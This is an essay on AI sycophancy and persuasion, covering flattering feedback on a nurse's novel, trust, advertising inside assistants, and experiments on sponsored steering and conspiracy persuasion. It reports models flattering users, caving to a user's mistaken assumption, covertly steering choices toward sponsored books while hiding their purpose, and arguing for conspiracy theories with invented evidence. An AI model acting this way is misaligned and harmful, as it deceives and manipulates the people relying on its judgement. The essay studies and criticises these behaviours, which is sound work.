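In his essay *How to know a flatterer from a friend* (*Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*), the Greek writer Plutarch, who lived in the first and second centuries, says that self-love makes people flatter themselves and so readily accept flattery from others. He argues that flattery works against the Delphic oracle's command to "Know thyself" by keeping people ignorant of their own qualities, so that they neither develop the good ones nor correct the bad.

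Plutarch also repeats the philosopher Carneades' remark that riding is the only thing the sons of kings learn properly. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling opponents let them win, but a horse doesn't know who is a prince and throws anyone who rides badly.

The value of the horse's opinion is a matter of probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one first novel in ten is ready for agents. An adviser calls a ready book ready with probability a, and an unready one ready with probability b. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a book is ready once the adviser has said so is:

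0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b)

| Adviser | Approves a ready book (a) | Approves an unready book (b) | Chance that an approved book is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reader | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Partial flatterer | 95% | 70% | 13% |
| Complete flatterer | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Even if the nurse's book is ready, the complete flatterer's praise may make her feel surer of it without giving her any better reason to think so. Xenophon made the same point when he wrote that the Spartan king Agesilaus was glad of praise from people who were also willing to blame him.

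Good writers also lose something when an assistant praises everyone. In an article on ArcaMax, Turner and Eisikovits describe how people whose conversation partner is always obliging start to wonder whether their ideas can really be that brilliant. A nurse who writes well can't enjoy the praise she has earned if she knows that the assistant praises everyone.

The fullest attempt to say where pleasantness turns into this kind of loss is a position paper by Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They define sycophancy as a "boundary failure" between social alignment and epistemic integrity. By social alignment they mean being polite, empathic and supportive, and by epistemic integrity they mean staying with truth and evidence, which includes correcting the user when necessary. A reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

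- The user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, openly or by implication.
- The reply moves towards it, for instance by agreeing, by building on a shaky assumption or by offering praise without grounds.
- The move costs accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that the user needed.

Li and colleagues suggest testing the third condition by asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. A reply can be sycophantic even if nothing in it is false. Warmth and agreement are not enough to make it sycophantic, as the paper illustrates with conversations with ChatGPT. In one, a user doubts a way of framing an idea and the model encourages further thought, which Li and colleagues count as legitimate support. In another, a user disputes the model's suggestion based on an assumption about what a professor thinks.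 The model drops its position and praises the user's judgement without examining the assumption, which they count as sycophancy.

The adviser question works for the nurse's weaker draft, because a candid editor would have mentioned the ninety pages. But a candid editor would also have said that the good novel was ready, so the assistant passes there even though it would have said the same about any book. The question does not reveal this problem because it is applied to one reply at a time, and whether praise is informative depends on what the assistant says about many books. Researchers could detect the problem by submitting the same novel with its middle made worse and checking whether the praise changes.

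Li and colleagues consider the objection that no general definition of a fault will work, because what counts as one differs between, for example, emotional support and teaching. They reply that this variation makes a shared standard more necessary. That is a fair reply, but most of the disagreement will then be about what the ideal adviser would have said. Two good editors, for instance, might disagree about whether the middle of a novel is too slow.

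The argument from knowledge is also limited in how much harm it can establish, because a partial flatterer still knows things. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot made people more accurate than no chatbot did. The nurse may have been better off asking, but her complaint is that she got much less of a judgement than she had reason to think she was getting.

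### Does a thumbs up count as consent?

A developer could answer that the user liked the reply, and that millions of people who like such replies have in effect agreed to them. On this argument, a critic who objects on their behalf overrules their choice.

Training selected this pleasing style of reply because people click on it. Their clicks show that the selection worked, but not whether they would approve on reflection, since the clicks would look the same either way. *Governing AI through character* describes how Anthropic opens its public account of research into hidden objectives with *King Lear*. Two daughters flatter the king because they understand his test, and the truthful one fails it, so Lear cannot tell from the declarations of love he receives who loves him.

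Praise can affect people even when they don't believe it. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and raised their opinion of the computer, even when they recognised the flattery as insincere or inaccurate. Plutarch made a related point when he wrote that a friend appeals to the reasonable part of the soul and a flatterer to the irrational part. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, hypothesises that feeling understood may be enough to draw vulnerable users into a belief, whatever the belief is. But the review also notes that people in mental health settings value kind and validating replies.

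So approval won in this way is weak evidence of consent. We can strengthen it by asking whether the user would still approve if she knew how the praise came about. The answer depends on why she wants the praise. In Book 8 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that most people enjoy honour from the powerful as a sign of favours to come, while those who want honour from good and knowledgeable people hope to confirm their opinion of themselves.

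A person can knowingly agree to be flattered if she only wants a pleasant evening, but not if she wants confirmation, because praise confirms nothing once she knows she would have received it anyway. The nurse wanted confirmation, since she asked whether her book was ready. She approved of the praise because she mistook it for an honest assessment, and liking flattery under that mistake isn't consenting to it.

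### Reliance without a commitment

Nobody objects when people rely on thermometers, which have no commitment to anyone. But an assistant that tells the nurse how much it enjoyed her characters and how much it wants her to succeed suggests that something is looking after her interests. In Baier's terms, it invites trust and not mere reliance.

An AI assistant that invites trust by pleasing people may have little to back up that invitation. Du and colleagues contrast AI sycophancy with the human kind, which happens within ranks, roles and long acquaintance. An employee who flatters his manager has to work with her next month, and his knowledge and position limit what he can plausibly say. The assistant can be expert, colleague and confidant in one conversation, and no "enduring commitments" limit its agreement. Yet people trust it more for agreeing, as the participants in Cheng and colleagues'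 study did, even though this behaviour makes it less worthy of their trust.

This argument explains better than the others what is wrong with the praise when the novel is good. A night watchman who sleeps through his shift has let down the warehouse owner even if nobody breaks in. Similarly, the nurse relied on someone or something to have judged her book. If the praise didn't depend on the book's quality, the book wasn't judged, and the praise was right only by luck.

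The nurse's complaint of being let down is best directed at the company. If the company advertised honest feedback but trained the system to win approval, it broke its promise. Even if it promised nothing, it chose to give the system a manner that invites people to expect something.

The company might point to the familiar notice that AI can make mistakes, but that notice doesn't mention a bias towards praise. A reader who expects only mistakes will assume that an overgenerous verdict is no more likely than a harsh one, so the nurse has no reason to discount the praise.

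Another of Plutarch's tests is that a friend is always keen for his friend to have many other friends. A trustworthy assistant would likewise be glad, or act as if it were, for the nurse to show her chapters to a writing group. In the ArcaMax article, Turner and Eisikovits argue that sycophancy severely limits any friendship with a chatbot, because Aristotle's best kind of friendship rests on trust and equality. That will worry people who want an AI friend, but the nurse was looking for a reader.

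### In defence of pleasing people

Plutarch himself makes part of the old case for pleasantness. In *How to know a flatterer from a friend*, he warns against suspecting everyone who is good company. He says that friendship is "not a dull tasteless thing", that deserved praise is as much a friend's duty as criticism, and that people accept a rebuke more patiently from someone who also notices their virtues. An anonymous note of 1882, *Perils of Flattery*, says that timely praise spurs people to greater effort, whereas flattery stops them by making them believe they have already reached their goal. A first-time novelist who hears only faults, for example, may never finish the second draft.

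These arguments support a warm tone, but they don't require the assistant to distort its judgement. It could praise the opening, then kindly tell the nurse about the ninety pages and suggest how to fix them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) likewise notes that a system can stay warm while correcting a fact or declining a harmful request.

Tone and judgement are harder to separate in training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, gave models the same questions before and after training for warmth, with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. Comparing the answers with and without the remark let them distinguish deference to the user from ignorance. They found that training for warmth can make models less accurate, so a developer who trains for a kinder tone can't assume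 that the model's judgement is unchanged.

People are also entitled to prefer cheerful friends, and companies now let users make a similar choice about AI assistants. An essay in Time reports that OpenAI introduced a range of personalities for its assistant in November 2025, including professional, friendly, candid and quirky. Such a choice deserves respect, but it is mainly a choice of tone. A user who picks "friendly" hasn't asked the assistant to hide the faults in her novel, and an assistant with a gruff personality could hide them too.

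Another defence is that human friends flatter too. Most people who show a first novel to their friends hear that it is wonderful, and few philosophers would call those friends vicious. But the nurse knows which friend praises everything and which will tell her the truth, so she can choose whom to ask. In *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments about AI companions, one commenter valued her husband's disagreement because it kept her out of an echo chamber. Commenters on different sides of the debate complained that AI agrees too readily, although some comments complicated that complaint. An assistant that flatters does so on every subject and to every user, so people can't choose a franker copy of it.

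The charge of paternalism is the hardest to answer. Suppose the nurse writes, "I've had an awful week. Just tell me what's good about it." An assistant that responds with a critique of chapter five overrides an adult's judgment about what she needs to hear. A developer who trains millions of copies to do this imposes one view of the good life, perhaps that of people who enjoy criticism, on users who never asked for it. Bluntness can also do harm, since the assistant could be wrong about the middle of the book and she might abandon a good novel.

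The defence is right on this point. She asked for the strengths and not for a verdict, so an answer listing only strengths is honest, and the assistant should give it. But by the same principle, the original reply was wrong, because there she did ask for a verdict. An adviser who withholds one because she might not enjoy it has also decided what is good for her. Whether an answer respects her depends on whether it answers her question, and a frank answer can fail to do that just as a flattering one can.

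One difficult case is a user who asks an assistant to praise everything he writes, fully understands what he is getting and keeps this up for years. He may be harming himself, and Plutarch would say that he is using the assistant to feed his self-love. But nobody seems to have deceived him or betrayed his trust, so the objection to his arrangement can't be the same as the nurse's.

### Earning trust and inducing it

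An assistant earns a user's trust by being reliable on matters the user can check. It induces trust by giving cues that people associate with reliability, whether or not it is reliable. The distinction doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or on whether the reply is friendly.

An assistant could reply in two ways to the nurse's first question, about the draft with the slow middle. In the first reply, it says that it loved every minute with her characters, that she has a rare voice and that careful work like hers deserves readers. In the second, it says that the opening is gripping, but that nobody makes a decision that changes the story between pages 110 and 200. It suggests that she summarise each of those chapters in one line. It adds that it can't tell what agents are buying this year, and that a novelist who has recently found an agent would know better.

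The first reply gives her nothing to check, and it would suit almost any manuscript. If she trusts the assistant more afterwards, it is because the reply was warm and seemed attentive. She can test the second reply in an afternoon, and if the chapters turn out to be full of decisions, she will trust the assistant less. The assistant has also told her where its competence ends. The second reply could be as warm as the first.

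However, an assistant can also earn trust by being honest about small matters, then use it to flatter people about large ones. Plutarch describes flatterers who imitate a friend's frankness by criticising trifles. When asked to look over a bad piece of writing, they complain that the paper is rough and the copyist careless. An assistant could correctly fix forty commas in the nurse's novel and then call its weak plot superb. After checking the corrections, she might reasonably but wrongly trust the assistant's opinion of the plot too.

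An assistant can earn trust only on the kinds of questions where the user has been able to check its answers. Its record can't earn it much trust on plots, marriages and careers, where clear feedback seldom comes. It can still give reasons the user can examine, encourage her to ask other people, and avoid sounding more certain or more devoted than its record supports. Even page numbers can merely make an answer seem reliable, since invented ones look just as careful until the user checks them.

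## Does the danger lie in single conversations or in who controls them?

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, argues that persuasive AI can be dangerous because of who controls it, even if nothing is wrong with any of the conversations. For example, an assistant might flatter nobody, give every user sound reasons and admit what it doesn't know, while one company decides how it answers a billion people.

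McKenna deliberately considers a favourable case, in which AI systems offer genuine arguments for conclusions that their owners believe. He sees nothing irrational in being persuaded by them. If a chatbot gives a man good arguments for lower taxes, and he thinks them over and changes his mind, he has responded to evidence as he would with a friend. McKenna's main worry is about where a society gets its arguments. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

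1. Most disputed questions have good arguments on more than one side.
2. Nobody can think of them all alone, so people depend on a "marketplace of arguments", which works well when it offers a fair sample from every side.
3. People need time and effort to produce and spread arguments, whereas an AI system can produce huge numbers in minutes.
4. Only a few companies have the money, skills and equipment to build leading models.
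5. A few companies could therefore come to decide which arguments most people meet.
6. This would be bad even if they meant well, because they could be wrong about which arguments are good.

McKenna's argument depends on the quantity of AI persuasion and the concentration of control over it, not on AI arguing better than people. The studies he used found AI and people about equally persuasive, and he doubted that AI would get far ahead. AI has since beaten expert persuaders in typed conversations, which adds to his worry.

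The weakest step is the move from the fourth to the fifth. Few companies can build a leading model, but anyone can use one to argue for almost anything. McKenna notes that the same chatbot will argue for or against eating meat. People can also download models, and the levers study showed that they can make even a small one persuasive. Producing arguments also doesn't mean that people will hear them, as the campaigns of 2026 discovered.

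The argument is stronger if many companies can produce arguments but few have people's attention. A company whose assistant people already consult has their attention, and the way it trains the assistant influences which considerations the assistant raises without being asked. Users may still hear only one side even if the company favours neither. Suppose half the users support a higher minimum wage and half oppose it, and the assistant pleases everyone by giving them arguments for their own side. The arguments are balanced across all the conversations, yet nobody has heard the other side. A fair marketplace therefore has to give a fair sample of arguments to each person, not just to society as a whole.

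### Small effects on many people

Political philosophers made an earlier structural argument about automated influence, the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target messages that change their behaviour. They had search engines, social media feeds and online advertising in mind. They distinguish complaints about interactions, in which one party wrongs another, from structural complaints about how a practice distributes power, knowledge and resources. In their view, familiar objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are often weak as complaints about interactions and much stronger as structural ones.

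Exploitation may be visible only when users are considered together. One person's data is worth almost nothing, so someone who exchanges it for a free service has not obviously had a bad deal. But the combined data of all users produces great wealth and knowledge, which the companies control. Users never bargained over this because they never acted as a group.

Refusing to share data doesn't help an individual much, because a company may need data from only a fifth of its users to make predictions about the rest. Similarly, when an assistant is trained on approval, a user who never clicks thumbs up still gets one shaped by the people who do.

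The same philosophers use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that probably won't change any given person's behaviour but has a large total effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million people vote in an election and half of them use the same assistant. If a slight slant in its answers makes one user in 200 switch sides, 50,000 people switch. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 100,000 votes, or half a percentage point, which could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues' field experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size.

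A company with a billion users could easily measure such an effect, while outsiders have to guess or, like Velez and colleagues, build their own assistant. The critique of automated influence adds this difference in knowledge to McKenna's argument. It also makes the remedy political, because no individual has a right to a particular distribution of power, so societies have to decide together which one they want.

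The critique fits AI assistants less well in one respect. Its defenders thought individual complaints were weak partly because online advertising has so little effect on each person, but a long conversation with an AI model can change someone's opinions substantially. Neither structural argument explains why it was wrong to praise a novel whose middle was too slow, since the nurse who wrote it would have had the same complaint if the assistant had only a hundred users.

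### Selling access to trust

Whoever controls an assistant can make money from users' trust in it. Suppose users ask an assistant which hearing aid to buy, and the maker of one brand earns £300 on each sale. If one user in a hundred buys that brand when the assistant recommends it, each recommendation is worth £3 to the maker. If trust raises that to ten in a hundred, each recommendation is worth £30. The assistant's owner could charge the maker for the extra £27, although the hearing aid is no better.

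Some evidence suggests that assistants already influence shopping. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) found that after an assistant mentioned a brand, people who had shown no recent interest in it searched for it and visited its website or a retailer's. The study did not observe sales, and something else in the same session could have prompted the interest.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 to people on its free plan and on Go, a paid plan. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which by then covered 89 countries.

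The table gives the main companies' stated positions. Most come from *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) and were collected in May. The later news about Google comes from *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) and *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026).

| Service | Position on advertising |
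|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers, with no influence on the answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers, with an explanation of how they relate to the conversation |
| Google AI Mode | Labelled ads alongside answers, and on follow-up questions in the US |
| Gemini app | Google is hiring a director to develop ads that draw on several messages in a chat |
| Meta AI | Conversations may help target ads on Meta's platforms; no disclosed paid placement in answers |
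| Perplexity | Product listings in which advertisers cannot buy a place |
| Claude | No ads, and no advertiser influence on answers |

AI companies that sell ads say they keep them separate from the advice their systems give. At OpenAI, one language model reads the conversation and proposes ads, while a separate system writes the reply, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). OpenAI has also promised that advertisers will not see users' chats. But Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, points out that the company reserved the right to "support additional formats, objectives and buying models". OpenAI has already changed its ad rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

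Labels suit only the most visible kind of commercial influence, the mention of a product. Qiu and Mei describe three less visible kinds: framing the information, steering people towards an action, and shaping their preferences over time. If an answer leaves out the cheaper hearing aid, there is nothing to label. They define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(product recommended or chosen, with the intervention) − P(the same, without it)

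Calculating it requires running the assistant both ways, which outsiders usually can't do. Qiu and Mei also stress that commercial influence can be good for users, since a relevant ad may show the man a hearing aid he would not have found.

An assistant can steer people through the questions it asks. It might ask the man about battery life, where the sponsored product does well, and never ask whether he struggles to hear in noisy rooms. A recommendation based on his truthful answers could still be wrong for him. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. A mild commercial instruction had no effect, but explicitly directing the assistant's questions did.

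### Do users notice paid steering?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chat with one of five leading models. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. To calculate the detection score, they took the share of the books each participant named as promoted that really were, counted it as zero for anyone who noticed no bias, and averaged the results.

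| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The share of people who chose a sponsored book did not clearly change when a chat replaced the search page, but it more than doubled when the model was told to persuade them. The tactics most closely linked to success made the alternatives look worse, either by attaching warnings to them or by describing them in a few flat words. This is only a correlation, because the models chose when to use each tactic. Only 22% of participants noticed any bias when the model was persuading without labels, and 15% when it was also hiding its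 purpose. Most of those who noticed could tell which books it was promoting.

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The true reduction could be anything from zero to about 12 points. The researchers also recruited the groups being compared weeks apart. The labels clearly left most of the effect in place, but the experiment doesn't show that they are useless.

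The participants had little at stake. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of their book, over 60% in every version took the dollar. Salvi and colleagues argue that the models created real conviction, because people the models had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others did. But people may have cared too little about either book for the steering to matter. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of people in the persuasion versions switched from the book to the dollar, compared with about 1% of those who had used the search page. Someone spending thousands of pounds on hearing aids would probably check more carefully. But a real advertiser could match products to people instead of sponsoring them at random.

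The ads that companies now describe are closer to the experiment's neutral descriptions than to its persuasive versions, so the results are fairly reassuring about present practice. But they also show how much a company could gain by letting sponsors influence the advice itself, since the persuading model raised sponsored choices by 34 points over placement alone.

### What people think of campaigns that use AI

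A campaign can also use an AI system to argue for its side, and people may object to this whether or not it changes their minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the US and the UK to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each participant then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to them. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign would use a person or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. The table shows the effect of each change on seven-point scales, with the US figure first.

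| | Persuading instead of informing | Chatbot instead of person |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of a threat to their freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 (neither significant) |

People mostly saw persuasion as pressure, and the use of AI as an improper way to campaign. A campaign's use of a chatbot did not make them less willing to talk, although willingness was already low. A campaign that only counted conversations would therefore miss the damage to its reputation. In the UK, the chatbot harmed the organisation's image more when the campaign aimed only to inform people than when it aimed to persuade them. A civic group offering neutral information could damage its reputation more by using AI than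 an openly partisan campaign would.

The participants were reacting to a description, and to a campaign they opposed. They might be more tolerant of a chatbot from their own side, or of one they had talked to. Public disapproval also doesn't prove that a practice is illegitimate, since people sometimes object to harmless novelties. But it gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI, because disclosing it may provoke disapproval they could otherwise avoid.

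People could agree on rules for AI persuasion and still disagree about whether a chatbot follows them. McKenna imagines health officials using a chatbot to persuade people to accept a new vaccine. Even if everyone agreed that AI may persuade people only of true things, people who doubt the vaccine would say the chatbot broke this rule, and might trust the technology less afterwards. The chatbot's legitimacy would then depend partly on who decides what counts as true. Health officials in a democracy at least answer to an elected government, whereas users never chose the company behind their assistant to make that decision.

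### Can competition or a loyal assistant solve the problem?

No company has the market to itself. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), and anyone who dislikes ads can use Claude. Users can switch in a few minutes, which puts real pressure on companies to correct faults that users can see, such as GPT-4o's extravagant praise in April 2025. But people don't leave over steering they haven't noticed, and 85% of participants noticed nothing when the model in the book experiment hid its purpose. Even someone who switches still lives with the result of an election in which assistants influenced how other people voted.

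ChatGPT's more expensive plans don't have ads, so people who can't afford those plans are more exposed to commercial influence. OpenAI replies that advertising helps pay for free access for more than a billion people. That is a substantial benefit, and many of those people would probably accept a labelled ad in return. But it would not justify selling influence over the advice itself, because users can't weigh free access against influence that the company hides from them.

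Another reply is that people will have their own AI systems to defend them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, when gently nudged by their operators, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. It reports that a request for a table, about thirty tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process), defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Users don't have to detect any bias for this to work, and a personal assistant could make the request automatically. However, a table can't include a flight that the seller's system leaves out. The assistant also has to act in the user's interest. If the same few companies supply it, users have to trust them again, and an assistant trained on approval might agree that the expensive flight is a good choice. Users could avoid relying on those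 companies by running a model on their own computers, but that model might still have been trained on approval.

Newspapers, radio and television also gave a few owners great influence over which arguments the public heard. McKenna compares AI to these earlier media as a technology of persuasion. The comparison is a good reason to doubt predictions of disaster, since democracies survived broadcasting. But many democracies treated concentrated ownership as a risk and limited how many stations or newspapers one owner could control. Rivals could also hear a broadcast and answer it the next day, whereas they can't hear what an assistant tells each user in private. Unlike television viewers, though, an assistant's users can ask for the opposing case and usually get it. How much this helps depends on how often people ask, which the companies are in the best position to know.

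## What norms should an AI persuader follow, and do they work?

Human persuaders have different obligations depending on their role. Advertisers may praise their own products and ignore everyone else's, provided they make no false claims and people can tell that they are seeing an advertisement. An advocate in court may argue for one side but must not mislead the judge. Doctors must explain a treatment's risks as well as its benefits and put the patient's health before their own income. Friends may plead and nag and need not be impartial, but they should mean well.

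These permissions depend on safeguards around the persuader. Customers are sceptical of advertising, the other side answers the advocate, a regulator can stop a bad doctor from practising, and friends have to face the person they advised. An AI assistant can play all four roles in one conversation without most of these safeguards. Suppose a man of 58 with high blood pressure asks an assistant whether he should join a gym. The reply could look the same whether it came from a general assistant, one on a gym chain's website or one from his health insurer. A sensible starting point is to hold the assistant to the standard of whichever role he has good reason to think it is playing. If it has encouraged him to expect something like a doctor's advice, it shouldn't sell to him like an advertiser.

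In 1999 two researchers proposed eight principles for designers of persuasive technology. One of their examples of the technology was a simulated baby that cried at night to discourage teenagers from becoming parents. Designers should not have aims or motives that would be wrong if they persuaded people without the technology, and they must answer for results they could reasonably have predicted. Two principles protect privacy. The rest require designers to disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, never to misinform, and never to persuade people of anything that the designers themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. The researchers stressed accuracy because people expect some dishonesty from a salesman and can often sense it, but do not expect it from a machine.

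Principles about motives and intended outcomes were written for technology that somebody builds in order to persuade. They give little guidance on an approval-optimised assistant, which can persuade without anyone intending it. Principles about predictable results, accuracy and disclosure still apply.

### Should AI meet a stricter standard than people?

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue in *Truthful AI* that AI systems should be more truthful than we require people to be. Law and custom often punish a lie only if the speaker meant to deceive, which is hard to establish for a machine. Employees may also refuse to lie for a company because they could be personally liable, a deterrent that doesn't apply to a model. High standards would also be easier to justify and enforce for AI, because a person's freedom to say false things deserves more protection than a machine's, and evaluators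 can check a model's statements automatically and in large numbers.

A strict standard could still allow things people enjoy, such as fiction and role play, because a villain who lies in a story doesn't mislead the reader, and Evans and colleagues allow for exceptions. A stronger objection is that "stricter than people" is too vague, because people's obligations vary so much. The standard for the man's assistant should be much stricter than an advertiser's but need not be stricter than a good doctor's. Unlike the rules for salesmen, which don't cover how their character was formed, it should also cover how developers train the assistant.

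### State only what is true

Evans and colleagues distinguish an honest system from a truthful one:

honest: if the system states S, it believes S

truthful: if the system states S, S is true

"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) bases its standard on truth rather than honesty for two reasons. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are hard to identify. Also, if training rewards a system both for saying something false and for being honest, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

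No system can avoid every error, so the proposed standard is to avoid "negligent suspected-falsehoods". Judges won't always know the truth, so a suspected falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false. It is negligent if an AI system of its time could feasibly have recognised this. If the assistant tells the man that he can stop taking his tablets once he joins a gym, the statement is negligent, because any current model could work out that this is often untrue. If it gives him opening hours that the gym changed a minute ago, the statement is false but not negligent. Nobody has to prove why the system made a statement, and the standard can rise as models improve.

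Someone still has to decide what counts as false. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the judges and use them for censorship or propaganda, or that the accepted view could become impossible to challenge. They would therefore target only egregious falsehoods, let AI systems propose unorthodox theories and avoid binding judges too closely to earlier rulings. These limits make the standard safer but weaker, because the claims that most need a judge are often disputed.

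Costello and colleagues tested how a truth constraint affects persuasion. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 and discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief in the first three experiments.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
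|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the constraint, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them, although very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against them. OpenAI's own safeguards made almost no difference. In the first two experiments, participants rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, so a developer who looked only at ratings might have preferred the misleading version.

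Telling the model to be accurate reduced the harmful persuasion by about two-thirds but had no statistically significant effect on the beneficial kind. In 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to these conversations, but judging by the figures, they seem to account for only about half of it. The rest came from weaker arguments in the conversations where the model did promote the theory.

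This is strong evidence that truthfulness limits harm, at least when the harm is the spread of a false belief. However, a user who wants to mislead people will not add the instruction, so the developer has to build in the constraint. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16–23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build the constraint into a capable model, but the other three developers had not done so.

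### Give the reasons against as well as for

A truthful assistant can still mislead by choosing what to mention. The gym's assistant could truthfully tell the man that exercise lowers blood pressure, that every machine has a heart-rate monitor and that the gym's longest-standing members love it. It could also leave out that many members stop coming by spring and that brisk walking would also help.

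Costello and colleagues also found that a model can mislead people with accurate claims. Even among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 5 points under the truth constraint and by about 11 points without it. The model emphasised suggestive facts, omitted context and placed true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Fact-checkers struggle to catch this because no single claim is wrong.

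Evans and colleagues call a system "broadly truthful" if it also avoids misleading people with true statements, speaks clearly and states the limits of its knowledge. They think this is desirable but too vague to enforce. They suggest users could get some of the same benefits by questioning a system that avoids falsehoods. The man could ask, "Would a trusted third party say your answer was misleading?" If the assistant must answer truthfully, its selection of facts becomes harder to hide. But he has to think of asking, and the assistant may not be able to tell whether its answer was misleading.

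A norm that requires reasons on both sides puts that work on the persuader. One objection is that it can create false balance. An assistant that gave equal space to the case for a faked moon landing would leave people worse informed, and one that listed every drawback of exercise would bore the man or frighten him. Medicine has a better version of the norm, which requires a doctor to mention only the facts about an operation that could reasonably change the patient's decision. By this standard, the assistant has to mention that some gym members drop out and that the man could walk instead, but it can omit details such as the colour of the lockers.

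The evidence is indirect, because no experiment described here compared an assistant that followed this norm with one that stated only the truths that favoured it. Costello and colleagues showed that selective use of true statements can mislead people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the balance of a chatbot's arguments predicted people's choices better than its flattery did.

### Say what you are and whose interests you serve

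People need to know they are dealing with an AI system to judge some of what it tells them. The fake accounts on r/ChangeMyView, for example, described made-up experiences. But the man with high blood pressure already knows he is talking to a machine, so a reminder gives him no new information.

Labels also seem to have little effect on how persuasive a message is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages raised support for the policies by almost 10 points out of 100. Most people believed the labels, but this made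 no significant difference to how far the messages persuaded them. The gap between the AI label and no label was unlikely to be more than 2 points in either direction.

The July 2024 experiment described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier studies, reports mixed results. In one study, people found arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, especially compared with arguments they attributed to a human expert. In another, this effect was minimal when the message suited the reader's personality.

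Knowing whose interests the assistant serves is more useful to the man, because he can then consider what it may have left out. The evidence that disclosing this protects people is also weak. In the book experiment, "Sponsored" labels and a warning had no clear effect on how often people chose sponsored books. When Salvi and colleagues explained the sponsorship at the end, about 5% of participants in the labelled group gave up their book for a dollar, about the same share as in the two groups that the model had tried to persuade without labels. If the labels had made participants aware of the sponsorship, the explanation should have surprised them less.

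The disclosure norm is worth keeping even if it protects users only weakly. A patient is entitled to know that his doctor owns the clinic she recommends, even if he would go there anyway. But labelling an assistant doesn't justify a company's claim that its users are safe.

### Use no influence you would not be willing to disclose

A stricter norm covers methods as well as interests. Under it, a persuader should use only influence that it would be willing to explain to the person. The assistant could comfortably say, "I mentioned your blood pressure because it's your main reason to exercise," but it would be awkward to say, "I called you disciplined because people who hear that are more likely to sign up."

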